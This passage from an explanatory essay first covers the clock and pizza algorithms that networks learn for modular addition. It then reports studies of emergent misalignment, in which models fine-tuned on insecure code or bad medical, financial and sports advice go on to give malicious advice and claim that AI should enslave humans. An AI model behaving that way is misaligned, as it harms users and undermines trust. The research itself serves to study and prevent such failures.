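The "pizza" algorithm instead starts from the midpoint of the two positions. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre towards 7 o'clock. For 8 and 6, which also add up to 2, the midpoint is in the same direction but further out. For 11 and 3, it lies towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7. Each answer has its own line, and together the lines cut the dial into slices like a pizza. The network then only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

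The two methods leave different traces. If z is the angle of a possible answer, the clock gives it a score of

cos(x + y − z)

while the pizza gives it

|cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. For 10 and 4, their midpoint is at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't determine which line it is on. With a prime p, such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that gives a weak signal on one circle can give a strong one on another.

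Zhong and colleagues varied the attention in a one-layer transformer. When every token had the same fixed weight, attention could only add the two inputs together, and the networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Ordinary attention calculates its weights from the tokens and then multiplies the value vectors by them, so the network can multiply one input by another. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. As the researchers moved gradually from fixed to ordinary attention, the networks shifted from pizza to clock, although some used both algorithms or a more complicated one. The networks' width and starting weights also affected which algorithm they learned. Because all the networks had the same task, the choice of algorithm looks like a local trait that depends largely on architecture.

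By contrast, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are both instances of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and the right answer is the number that belongs to every circle's group. The researchers found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks without attention. Their theory also predicts that the number of circles a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and their experiments confirmed this.

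These findings are compatible, because they describe the networks at different levels. How a network combines two positions on a circle depends on its architecture, but using several circles and combining their evidence seems to be much more general. Similarly, a mouse and a giraffe have the same number of neck vertebrae, but the giraffe's are much longer.

Almost any two networks will match if the description is vague enough. For example, all networks that get every answer right compute the same function, but they may compute it in different ways. McCracken and colleagues' description is more informative because it rules out other methods that would work, such as memorizing a table of answers or adding normally and then subtracting p.

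A 2023 proof by Morwani, Edelman and colleagues may partly explain why the networks use circles. It shows that, for a simple network with one hidden layer and a particular activation function, the solutions with the largest margin consist of such circular patterns. The task also has a matching symmetry, since adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other doesn't change the answer. This suggests that the circles come from the task and a preference for large margins rather than from the transformer. But the proof doesn't cover the networks in which researchers found the clock and the pizza, and it doesn't show that every optimizer would reach such solutions.

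### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned in this way, compared with almost none before fine-tuning.

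In another version of the dataset, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. A model trained on that version learned to write the same kind of code but didn't become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment, and the cause seems to include what the examples imply about the intentions behind them.

The effect was weaker in the open models that Betley and colleagues tested. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues made it stronger and easier to study by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion parameters. It occurred whether the researchers adjusted all the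 weights or made a very small, restricted change to them. A group at OpenAI also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples, and in models that had never had safety training. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on one company's model, one dataset or one fine-tuning method.

It is still surprising that a model trained only on bad medical advice doesn't simply learn to give bad medical advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues took up this question in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first showed that the narrow solution exists. To find it, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

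total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + β × change in the model's answers on other subjects

The constant β sets the penalty's strength, and the change measures how far the new model's predictions differ from the original's. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere. The broad effect is therefore a bias in training, not a limit on what the model can represent.

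They then compared the two solutions. With the same size of change to the model, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data, so they call it more efficient. It was also more stable, since random disturbances raised its loss less. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model drifted back towards the general one.

This argument is based on the geometry of the loss. If the general solution has a lower loss and tolerates disturbance better, an optimizer should find it more easily and be more likely to stay there. But this is the loss landscape around a model already trained on a vast amount of text. Soligo and colleagues found that the direction associated with general misalignment also affects the model's predictions of ordinary text more than the narrow direction does. Pretraining may have made "give harmful answers" a simpler change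 than "give harmful answers about medicine only". In that case, the pretraining data helps to explain the geometry that leads fine-tuning to the general solution.

The replications can't test this, because all the models learned from similar human writing, in which people who give malicious advice on one subject are often malicious in other ways. The models were also all transformers, and the main experiments used Adam or close relatives of it. Pascanu and colleagues point out that changing the architecture of a large pretrained model is usually impractical, but researchers can still choose a different optimizer for fine-tuning. Repeating the medical experiment with SGD or Shampoo, and stopping each run at the same training loss, would show whether the preference for the general solution persists. Testing the role of pretraining would be much more expensive, because researchers would have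 to train models from scratch on text in which giving bad advice on one subject is only weakly related to a person's conduct elsewhere, and then fine-tune them on the same harmful examples.
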